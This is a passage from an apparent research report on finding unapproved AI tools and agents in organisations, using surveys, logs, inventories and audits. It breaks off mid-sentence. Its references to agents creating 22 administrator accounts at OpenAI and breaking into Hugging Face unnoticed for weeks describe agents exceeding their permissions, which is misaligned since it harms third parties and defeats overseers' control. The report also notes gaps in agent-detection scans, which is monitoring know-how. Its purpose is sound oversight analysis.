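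An IT department can detect shadow IT without relying on employees' honesty by scanning computers for installed software, analyzing network traffic and checking purchase records, though employees can sometimes evade all three. These methods are much better at detecting that a product is in use than at showing what it does. A scan of JPMorgan's computers, for example, would have shown that they had Excel, which everybody already knew. Purchase records show who is paying and how much, but they miss free accounts.

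An amnesty invites people to register their unapproved systems without punishment. It can reveal what detection misses, such as a system's purpose and who depends on it. The framework that Klotz and colleagues drew from the literature has no category for amnesties, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on results. More encouragingly, according to their review, employees may come forward to get help when the IT department offers to support unapproved systems.

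Even if they aren't punished, however, employees who disclose a shadow system may lose control of it. In *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2017), three companies decided in 62% of cases to rebuild the shadow systems they detected or to move some of the work to the IT department. An employee who expects the same after an amnesty might reasonably stay silent. A promise that registered systems can keep running for, say, a year unless they are dangerous would probably get more systems registered than a promise not to punish anyone.

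An organization that runs both an amnesty and a scan can also estimate how many systems it has missed. Suppose employees register 60 systems, the scan finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The amnesty brought in half of the systems the scan found. If the two methods are independent, it brought in about half of all the systems, so the total is about 120. The two lists contain 100 different systems, so about 20 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a person who is hiding a system from the scan is unlikely to register it.

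Under recognized local ownership, a department keeps running its own system openly, an arrangement researchers call business-managed IT. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from shadow IT because the IT department knows about the system and the two sides can divide the work. For example, the department that runs the system might decide what it should do, while IT provides the platform and manages the security risks.

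This looks like the best general arrangement, since it keeps the speed people wanted and gives them less reason to hide. Webfuse came close to it under its faculty. The system had thorough documentation, formal job descriptions for its developers and no task that only one person could do. These measures took care of managers' greatest fear about shadow systems, the sudden loss of a key developer.

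Departments can safely own the tools they work with, within two limits. First, someone outside the department should decide whether a system is critical. At APEX, users made that decision about their own systems, and few chose a classification that meant more paperwork. Second, a department should not own the tools that other people use to check on it. At JPMorgan, the person who ran the risk model answered to the traders whose risk it measured.

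### How far the comparison with AI goes

For an ordinary employer, unapproved chatbots and writing assistants are much like the cloud services of ten years ago. Employees can get them in minutes, the approved alternative may be worse or may not exist, and security staff find out late. The same remedies should work about as well as they did then. AI that an employer has approved is more like the London Whale case. A hospital might review a product once, when it only summarizes notes, then miss an update that lets it send messages to patients.

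The comparison with shadow IT is weaker for agents, because a spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it. Even with the formula at JPMorgan, someone had to paste in the data each day. Agents can set up things that no employee asked for, such as the 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI, and no employee could have owned up to those in an amnesty. Training, policies and local ownership are limited in the same way, because they all work by changing what people do.

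Agents also leave less time to catch problems. Webfuse ran for years before anyone tried to shut it down, and the losses at JPMorgan built up over months, but agents broke into Hugging Face within days of OpenAI restarting its evaluations.

AI developers have a large advantage over the IT departments of the past because their researchers can't buy access to an unreleased model with a credit card. The model runs only on computers the company owns or rents, so the company can practically require everyone to use it through a gateway, which was never practical for personal computers. Like employees anywhere, though, their staff could still paste confidential work into a competitor's chatbot.

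APEX had this advantage too, but its records showed only who was using the central computer and how much. It had never required anyone to state what a program was for or what would happen if it failed. A developer that logs only the computing each team uses would have about the same information.

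## Surveys and network data on unapproved AI at work

Employers know about shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use for work without approval, mostly from surveys, and the results vary widely. In 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), 27% of employees admitted to using such tools, compared with 80% in a survey by the security company UpGuard, according to TechIntelPro's *UpGuard Report* (2025). Several other surveys found rates in between, including one by BlackFog (2026), which sells software against data theft; Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026); and one by the news site Cybernews, summarized in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* covers British employees.

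| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question covered | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, including 1,901 IT and security staff | AI applications the company had not bought or approved | 27% |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | Any use, ever, without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
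| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | AI tools the employer had not approved | 59% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Unapproved consumer AI tools, ever | 71% |
| UpGuard, 2025 | Employees worldwide | Unapproved generative AI tools | 80% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread arises because the surveys sampled different people. Okta surveyed only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months, so its 52% is a share of recent AI users. If half of all workers use AI, that equals 26% of workers, almost the same as 1Password's 27%. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of workers in advanced economies use AI, although the share is probably higher among office workers and has probably risen since.

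Survey results also depend on how often someone must use unapproved tools to be counted. Microsoft's figure falls from 71% to 51% when it includes only weekly users, and only 24% of the knowledge workers in Okta's survey said they used such tools regularly. In an "ever used" figure, someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 counts as much as someone who pastes customer emails into one every morning.

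"Unapproved" is the hardest word to interpret in these surveys. Of the people Cybernews surveyed, 23% said their company had no policy on unapproved AI, 16% didn't know whether it had one, another 16% said it actively encouraged such use, and 10% said it strictly prohibited it. If a company of 1,000 people had no AI policy and 600 of them used a public chatbot, a survey would count 60% of employees if it measured use of tools the employer had not formally approved, but none if it measured violations of the company's AI policy.

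Employees may not know that their company has an AI policy. In 1Password's survey, 6% of IT and security staff said their company had no AI policy. Among other employees, 16% said this, and another 11% didn't know what the policy was.

These differences are large enough to reverse comparisons between countries. Of the seven countries Okta surveyed, the United States had the most unapproved use, at 67% of workers. In a release about its survey, 1Password (2025) put the US at 25%, below Singapore, the UK, Germany and France. A security manager can't learn from these two surveys whether American staff are unusually prone to shadow AI.

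Most of the sponsors also sell products meant to address shadow AI. Okta's first recommendation is to assume that shadow AI exists and look for it with tools like its own Shadow AI Agent Discovery. Sponsors with such products have an incentive to choose wording that produces a high number, though 1Password had the same incentive and published the lowest figure in the table.

The study by Gillespie and colleagues is the best available check. A University of Melbourne team ran it independently, with partial funding from KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. Asked how they got their AI tools for work, 70% said they used free public ones and 42% said they used ones from their employer; some used both. If the 70% applies to the 58% of employees who used AI at work at least every few months,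 about 41% of all employees used free tools. That is close to the 39% that IDC (2025), a market research company, found in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Some employers allow free AI tools, so using one doesn't necessarily break a rule. But 56% of the workers had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The researchers thought workers might have underreported such behavior, even though the survey was anonymous, because people like to look good.

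Official statistics help little in measuring unapproved AI use. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about whether they use AI, but the person who fills in the form can report only the use they know about.

### What executives believe and what employees admit

In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident that their organization could see which AI tools its people used, while 52% of knowledge workers admitted using AI tools without approval. Okta concluded that the executives were overconfident.

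The executives may well have overstated their visibility, but the two figures don't contradict each other. If a security team logs every AI service and tolerates unapproved ones, an executive can be right about visibility even when half the staff use unapproved tools. The executives and workers also came from a recruited panel, and the published results don't match them by employer. Most of the executives were rating their own work, since 91% led or oversaw teams responsible for AI.

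Executives' confidence was no guide to how much unapproved use there was in their country. British executives were the most confident, at 96%, and 55% of British workers used unapproved tools. Canadian executives were the least confident, at 82%, and 50% of Canadian workers used them. Okta thought executives' confidence was better founded in France and Germany, where under a third of workers admitted to using unapproved tools. But if workers were distributed across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about 49 of them were French, and a figure of 31% from so few people could easily be off by 13 points in either direction.

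A better test would compare what leaders believe with a count of the AI tools in use. *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the security company DNSFilter did something close to this. On a normal business day, about one in seven organizations on DNSFilter's network connected to more than ten AI tools, but fewer than one in 100 IT leaders believed their own organization did.

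This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than Okta's, and it fits the gap that Cisco found for cloud services in 2015. But the leaders came from a poll of 400 IT and security professionals and may not have worked at the organizations on the network. A count of connections can also include websites with a chatbot on their help page, which few leaders would think of as an AI tool in use.

In a survey of 700 people by the software company ManageEngine, 70% of IT leaders said they had found unauthorized AI use at their organization, and 78% of employees said coworkers used unapproved tools.

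### Senior staff use the most

Senior people admit to more unapproved AI use than their subordinates in almost every survey that separates the two groups. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* gives Cybernews's figures of 93% for executives and senior managers, 73% for managers and 62% for professionals. A survey by the technology company TrustedTech found rates of 65% for decision-makers and 31% for the staff below them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. Nitro's *The Hidden Risk of Shadow AI and How to Solve It* reports a smaller gap, 68% against 50%.

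In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

The surveys agree much more closely on this pattern than on the overall level of unapproved use, which makes the pattern more believable. Part of the explanation is innocent, because a chief executive might reasonably regard their own decision to use a tool as approval. Even so, the security team has to enforce its rules on people who can cut its budget. UpGuard found that 68% of security leaders used unauthorized tools themselves, so some of the staff responsible for finding shadow AI have a personal reason not to search thoroughly.

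In the Cybernews survey, 57% of employees using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Those managers may not tell security staff. Requiring managers to report the use they know about might reveal more than warning employees again.

### Policies, bans and having no approved tool

Gillespie and colleagues compared workers according to the policy they said their employer had. Among those who used AI, the share who had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools was highest under a ban:

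| Employer's policy on generative AI, as reported by employees | Share who had uploaded such material |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Guides its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure whether there is a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The researchers took this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective. The comparison can't establish that bans cause leaks, however. Companies sometimes impose a ban because of a leak, as Samsung did in 2023 after staff uploaded source code to a chatbot. Companies with the most sensitive data are also more likely to forbid AI, and their employees have more of it to upload.

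A ban can reduce the number of people uploading company data and still produce these percentages. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI, and 20 of those users (33%) upload company data. The company bans AI, and 39 people stop using it, most of them cautious users who had never uploaded anything. Of the 21 who continue, 14 upload data. The share of users who upload data has doubled to 67%, but their number has fallen from 20 to 14.

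Bans may have a worse effect on visibility than on leaks. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes three participants who used generative AI on personal laptops even though their employers had banned it completely. They kept it off company devices to protect themselves. One participant, who occasionally supervised other employees, had noticed colleagues using AI and "turned a blind eye". These professionals had more to lose than most from a ban because AI helped them keep up with sighted coworkers, but any employee can switch to a personal laptop.

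Having no approved tool seems to make people feel entitled to find their own. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. Okta asked users of unapproved tools for their reasons, and they made the same complaints that people made about IT departments in 1981: 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs.

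In Okta's survey, 80% of respondents said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. An approved tool therefore has to be as convenient as the one it replaces. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of employees used the free version of a tool their company had approved, so the register would list the right product, but the data would go to an account the company did not control.

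Only 6% of Okta's group said they hadn't known they needed approval, while earlier research on shadow IT found that most rule-breakers didn't know they were breaking a rule. These findings may not conflict, because Okta asked for reasons only from people who had already recognized their use as unapproved. It would have missed many of those who had never thought about whether their use was approved.

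None of these surveys followed a company before and after it introduced an approved tool or a policy. ManageEngine found that 91% of organizations claimed to have AI policies. This fits the idea that formal programs often miss the work actually being done, but testing it would require comparing those organizations with the other 9%. Random assignment would make a stronger test. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) describes a randomized experiment at a consulting firm that had no AI policy, in which some managers would learn that analysts had used GPT and others would not. Its outcome was whether managers would allow GPT, not how much a security team could see.

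### What network and sign-in logs catch

Unlike survey answers, network logs don't depend on anyone's honesty or on how a question defines approval. Cloudflare's *Unmasking the Unseen* explains that a company that routes its internet traffic through a monitoring service can see which employee used which AI tool, from which device and where. To see this, Cloudflare's customers have to turn on inspection of encrypted traffic, an optional feature.

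Netskope, a cloud security company, found that 47% of people using generative AI at work between October 2024 and October 2025 did so through personal accounts that their companies weren't overseeing (TechCentral.ie, *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread*, 2026). For the companies it covers, this figure is probably more accurate than any survey's. But those companies had all bought monitoring, so the share may be higher at others.

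Counts of tools are easier to misread than counts of users. Prompt Security, another vendor, found that organizations used an average of 67 AI tools and that 90% of them, or about 60, lacked official approval, according to Communications of the ACM. The seven or so approved tools could easily account for most of the use.

Sign-in logs cover less. Many companies use single sign-on, which gives employees one login for many applications and records each sign-in. IT and security staff in 1Password's survey said that, on average, 66% of their applications used single sign-on. The other third don't appear in these logs, nor do tools that IT doesn't know about.

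The table shows what three common sources of data would usually reveal about the same company. It draws partly on *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which compares methods of finding unapproved agents.

| Unapproved use | Network logs | Single sign-on logs | List of installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in a browser on a work laptop, through a personal account | Yes, while traffic passes through the company's monitoring | No | No |
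| The same chatbot on a personal phone | No, if the phone uses its own connection | No | No |
| New AI feature inside approved software | Often only the software | Only the software | Only the software |
| Homemade agent that calls a model over the internet | A connection, but not the program behind it | Usually not | No |
| Model running entirely on the laptop | No | No | Sometimes |

AI features can appear inside approved software without anyone installing or buying anything. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists these features and personal accounts among the things that reduce an organization's view of its AI. Employees can also extend approved tools. In BlackFog's survey, 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT's approval or oversight, slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools. If both figures are shares of the same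 2,000 people, some of them must have made unapproved connections with approved tools.

Approval may therefore be a poor guide to where the danger lies. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a later BlackFog survey of 400 security decision-makers. Of those whose organizations had suffered a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved. This doesn't show that approved tools are riskier per use, since they probably get more use and more sensitive data than unapproved ones. But a security team that looked only for unapproved tools would have missed the approved tool's role in most of these incidents.

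DNSFilter's poll shows how the decision to connect a tool has moved away from IT. At 36.8% of organizations whose employees used AI, staff could grant a new tool access to company systems and IT heard about it afterwards. At another 6.5%, nobody told IT. DNSFilter combined the two groups and warned that people who aren't responsible for the risk were making the decision at 43% of organizations. Visibility is much worse in the 6.5% group, though, because the larger group has something close to a notification rule, which works well enough if someone reads the notifications and can revoke access.

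### Unapproved agents

Agents are harder to count than chatbots, and much of the 2026 survey data on them is vague. In Okta's survey, 92% of executives said their organizations made widespread or moderate use of autonomous agents, but Okta's examples included Microsoft Copilot, which many people use as a chatbot. Only 34% said they always applied the same security controls to agents as to people. Even so, 95% were confident they could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. OpenAI, which has far more expertise than most employers, took about eight weeks to detect such behavior in the Hugging Face case.

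Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to tools or data. The vendor found such servers missing from companies' central inventories. It also estimated that security programs detect roughly a third of their organization's AI footprint, but it sells to those programs, and "footprint" is hard to define.

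An employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of code, so there may be no product to inventory. Similarly, monitoring services that match traffic against a catalog, such as Microsoft's catalog of more than 31,000 applications, cannot discover an application that isn't listed.

One alternative is to look for programs that, like agents, hold a connection to a remote service while running commands. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on a Windows computer, using 12 artificial agents and some ordinary programs. Both rules also flagged every "behavioral twin", a program identical to an agent except that it connected to a service with no AI. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most of the runs.

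The test was small, and the detector's results depended on when it scanned. It identifies some providers from a temporary record that Windows keeps for only one to five minutes, and it detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three. The detector is meant to run every hour, so a homemade agent that runs once for ten minutes has about a one-in-six chance of being active when a scan starts. If the agent leaves no other trace, the company will probably never know it ran.

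### Estimating the tools that nobody has found

A company with two separate lists of its AI tools can estimate how many tools are on neither, just as it could for shadow IT with an amnesty and a scan. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, putting it back and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

As an illustration, suppose a company's register lists 120 AI tools. Its network logs show 150, and 90 tools are on both lists. The register therefore contains 60% of the tools in the logs. If its 120 entries are also 60% of all the tools, the total is:

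120 × 150 ÷ 90 = 200

Together, the lists contain 120 + 150 − 90 = 180 different tools, so about 20 are on neither.

As before, this works only if being on one list makes a tool no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of shadow AI. A chatbot with 500 users will almost certainly be on both lists, while a tool that one person uses at home may be on neither. When both lists miss the same tools, the overlap is too large relative to the real total, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. If employees also use 50 unregistered tools only on personal laptops, the lists don't change and the estimate stays at 200, but the true total is 250 and 70 tools are missing instead of 20.

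The lists also have to be compiled independently, because copying tools from one to the other lowers the estimate. If IT staff had added 30 of the shared tools to the register after seeing them in the logs, the original register would have had 90 tools, 60 of them in the logs, and the estimate would be 90 × 150 ÷ 60 = 225. Poor matching raises the estimate. If 15 shared tools appear under different names and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 75 and the estimate rises to 240.

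A third list helps most when its gaps differ from those in the first two. Expense claims are a good candidate because they can include a subscription that someone uses only on a personal laptop.

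## Audits and field trials that measured what reporting misses

Comparing two lists of an organization's AI tools gives only an estimate of what both lists miss. An auditor can test a list more directly by finding something that staff should have reported and checking whether anyone did. Auditors in the United States have done this with AI at federal agencies and with harm to patients in hospitals. In India, economists ran an experiment on auditors.

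### Facial recognition at federal agencies

Federal investigators can often run a facial recognition search by logging in to a system owned by a state, a city or a company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked 14 agencies that used such outside systems in criminal investigations how they kept track of them. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), 13 of the 14 lacked complete, up-to-date information on which systems their employees used.

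Officials at one agency first told GAO that their employees did not use outside systems. They then polled the employees and learned of more than 1,000 searches. That count may be too low, since it depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Another agency also had to ask its field staff, who answered from memory.

Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service said they did not track the systems because they did not own them. The postal inspectors said that a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. By that reasoning, an employer would not track any chatbot that its staff use through a website. Difficulty was probably not the main obstacle, because seven of the 13 agencies either told GAO that tracking was feasible or raised no specific concerns. The other six did not comment.

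The agencies have since chosen quite different remedies, which GAO has followed. The last column of this table is inference.

| Agency | What staff have to do | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Arrange purchases through one technology branch | Free trials and borrowed logins |
| Marshals Service | Get approval before using a system | Use by people who don't ask |
| Customs and Border Protection | Notify the privacy office about new systems | Systems that nobody thinks to mention |
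| Secret Service | Enter the system's name, its owner and the date in the incident reporting software | Searches that nobody enters |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, until it gave up the technology | Send requests to one unit, with two licensed users | Favors from a local police force |

The Secret Service's method could reveal the most, because it covers individual searches and doesn't depend on a purchase. Two other agencies, which deal with firearms and drugs, still had no tracking in March 2026 and were waiting for a Justice Department policy that was on hold.

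GAO accepted these remedies based on written policies and new forms. It does not describe polling the investigators again, so there is no second count to measure how much better the agencies now know what their staff use.

### Federal AI inventories

Most federal agencies also have to keep an inventory of their AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined an early round of these inventories. Twenty of 23 large civilian agencies had listed a total of 1,241 current and planned uses, and 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies had left out required details, such as the responsible office or a contact person. Nine had included research projects that the instructions told them to omit, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

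Most of these are errors in describing systems that the agency had already found. GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in, not with a separate count of the systems agencies were running, so an agency with 30 systems could have passed by listing only three and describing them without errors.

When GAO audited the IRS, it looked for AI tools that the agency had not listed. Its auditors read documents and interviewed officials, and found several that the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

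The IRS's later lists are an even better check. In August 2022 the agency listed 10 uses of AI, and it later added 43 others that had begun before then. If all 53 belonged on the first list, that list covered 19% of them. Some probably didn't belong, because the rules about what to include kept changing, and some were only at an early stage in 2022. But the 53 also leave out any uses that nobody ever reported.

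Delays continued after 2022. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to spot possible insider threats among users of its systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. A list that runs this late can still help with planning, but it gives safety staff no chance to object before a system is in use.

The Department of Agriculture had listed 82 AI uses in operation, which it collected by asking their owners once a year. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the department's inspector general, concluded that nobody could verify that the list was complete, because it relied entirely on self-reporting. Inspectors looked up all 82 uses in the department's security register and found that 73 were missing. Those 73 had also gone into operation without the security authorization that every system needs.

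A security officer using the security register would therefore have known about 11% of the AI that another office in the same department had already listed. The inspectors don't report checking that register for AI missing from the inventory, so their comparison can't support a capture-recapture estimate of the total.

The department agreed to require an AI checklist for all its technology purchases. The checklist should catch most of the AI it buys, but not free tools or programs that employees write themselves.

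The Small Business Administration is a more extreme case. In GAO's 2023 review, it was one of three agencies that reported no AI. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, it published no inventory for 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, had seven entries. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general then found an unlisted pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but managers told the inspectors that it did not count as high-impact, a category that brings extra safeguards.

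Bracken noted that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract for a fraud prevention pilot in January 2026. If this was the missing project, it began after the year the inventory covered, so the omission may not have broken any rules. An annual inventory can meet all its requirements and still be months out of date.

### What the 2025 totals can and can't tell

The government's combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%. Their 2025 counts are almost the same, so the difference must come from the 2024 total. Government Executive used 1,757, and Brookings' percentage implies roughly 2,130.

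Whichever figure is right, growth in the list is a poor measure of growth in AI use. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, asked whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it better, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's inventory had grown unusually fast.

The reporting rules also leave out many uses of AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls it impracticable to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually. Agencies can instead certify that common uses exist, unless those uses are high-impact. This is a sensible way to save paperwork, but it means a department could give a chatbot to 50,000 employees without adding an entry that lists who is responsible for it.

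Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses already deployed had inventory entries missing some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. Some of these agencies may be managing the risks well but reporting badly, but an outsider can't tell which ones from the inventory.

### Model inventories at banks

In guidance issued in April 2011, known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors said they expected each bank to keep information on every model in use, in development or recently retired, and to make one party responsible for a firm-wide inventory. Each entry was to include the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people who developed and validated it, and the dates of past and planned validations.

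Validation means checking that a model works as intended and suits its use. Under SR 11-7, this was a job for people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Internal auditors would then check whether the inventory was complete and the validations had happened on time. The supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognize them and enough influence to get them fixed.

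JPMorgan's model reviewers seem to have lacked influence. They approved the London Whale model nine months after the guidance came out, and the bank did not make the change they asked for.

On April 17, 2026, bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance still covers validation, monitoring and governance. But supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies responsible. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving".

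A bank's credit-scoring model can therefore fall under the guidance while the agent a trader set up last week does not. Many banks will probably register agents anyway, since they already have the staff and forms. But when a business unit refuses, the risk staff can't cite the guidance. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so the gap may be temporary.

It is hard to know how well bank inventories work, because supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. The rule about having models checked by people with no stake in them is well designed on paper, but much of NASA's safety program was too, so the design alone doesn't show that the rule works in practice.

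### Incident reports in hospitals

Safety staff can be left out even when an organization openly approves an AI system. The Veterans Health Administration's AI leaders did not coordinate with the National Center for Patient Safety when the agency authorized two AI chat tools for use with patients' health information, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general also found no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of generative AI.

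An obvious remedy is to have staff report problems, which hospitals have long done. The inspector general of the US health department measured how much such reporting misses in a 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Physicians had already reviewed the records of a random sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and identified cases in which medical care harmed the patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals which of these cases were in their incident reporting systems.

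| Stage | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harm identified from patient records | 293 | 100% |
| In the hospital's incident reporting system | 40 | 14% |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 | 10% |
| Led to a change in policy or practice | 5 | 2% |

All the hospitals had reporting systems, so a survey limited to whether each hospital had one would have revealed no problem. Far more cases were lost at the first step than at any later one, so improving investigations could have helped with at most 40 of the 293 cases.

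Hospital administrators told the inspector general why they thought staff had not reported the rest. In 62% of all cases, they said staff had not seen the event as reportable, often because it looked like an ordinary complication. In another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Fear of punishment may be more common than these answers suggest, because administrators are the people a nurse would fear.

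Many hospital staff clearly did not share the inspector general's idea of what counted as harm, so the inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of potentially reportable events. OpenAI's severity-based triggers follow the same logic. Its on-call staff had apparently noticed the agents' activity but had not seen it as something to escalate, just as a nurse might notice an infection without thinking to report it.

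The inspector general later repeated the study with patients from October 2018. In 2025 it reported that hospitals had captured about half of the harm, and that staff still often missed cases because they did not consider them harm or did not normally record them. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later study appears to have counted other kinds of monitoring as well as incident reports.

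In 2011 David Classen and colleagues found an even lower share when they applied several methods of detecting harm to the records of 795 patients at three hospitals. Together the methods identified 393 cases. Voluntary reports accounted for four of these, while a systematic search of the records, using clues such as a sudden change of medication, found 354. The search included many milder cases that staff would have had little reason to report, so the 1% share understates how well voluntary reporting works in general. Even so, it seems clear that searching the records found far more harm than relying on staff to report it.

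### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can also fail to report what they find. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

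For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years. They kept the old system at about half of the factories, chosen at random, and made four changes at the others:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
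3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Auditors reported that 7% of factories under the old system exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeated measurements at these factories showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was genuine, the auditors identified only about 12% of the factories that broke the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

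Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

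The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the factories got all of them together. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only part of the scheme. An AI company might find it easy to pay its auditor a fixed fee and much harder to let somebody else choose the auditor, but nobody knows how much of the 80% a fixed fee would achieve alone.

### Random inspections

Ordinary records make it difficult to judge whether inspections work, because inspectors tend to visit after an accident or a complaint. The workplaces they visit therefore look more dangerous than others, even if every visit helps. California's workplace safety agency chose some inspections at random within high-injury industries, which avoids this problem.

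David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used those inspections for a 2012 article in *Science*. They compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove companies out of business.

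The study measured injuries rather than what managers knew, so it is only indirect evidence about visibility. Inspections may have revealed hazards to managers or frightened them into fixing hazards they already knew about. If inspections also made employers record injuries more carefully, the true reduction in injuries was larger than the measured 9.4%.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random group of factories. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution hardly changed. Inspectors had already been choosing to visit many of the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to factories whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish severely.

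Random checks are the best way to learn how common a problem is, but they may be an inefficient way to reduce it. An AI safety team with 100 hours for checks could spend 20 on randomly chosen projects and 80 on the projects it worries about most. The random checks would show whether the team is worrying about the right projects.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Large banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit function, a group of employees or contractors who check whether the company's controls work. The group reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose one for AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The auditors would check the safety teams' work along with everyone else's, but would not replace those teams.

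A chief audit executive would propose a plan, usually for the coming year, and the board would approve it. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. The questions in the last column, about OpenAI before July 2026, are illustrations and not part of their proposal.

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards are sound | High | Do the hacking tests measure the model's full ability? |
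| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Medium | Which workloads does no monitor read? |
| Governance | Oversight, escalation and decision rights | Low | Can on-call staff stop an evaluation themselves? |

System-level audits look like the best place to start for improving visibility. They address the first four links directly, and auditors can borrow methods from ordinary IT audits. Governance audits cost less and stay current for longer, but they can fail to reflect what is happening on the machines. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left a known software flaw unpatched, which led to its 2017 data breach.

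An auditor could measure a register's coverage with a fairly simple test. Suppose the auditor draws 200 jobs at random from those running on the company's computers and finds that 170 belong to registered deployments. The estimated coverage is 85%, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

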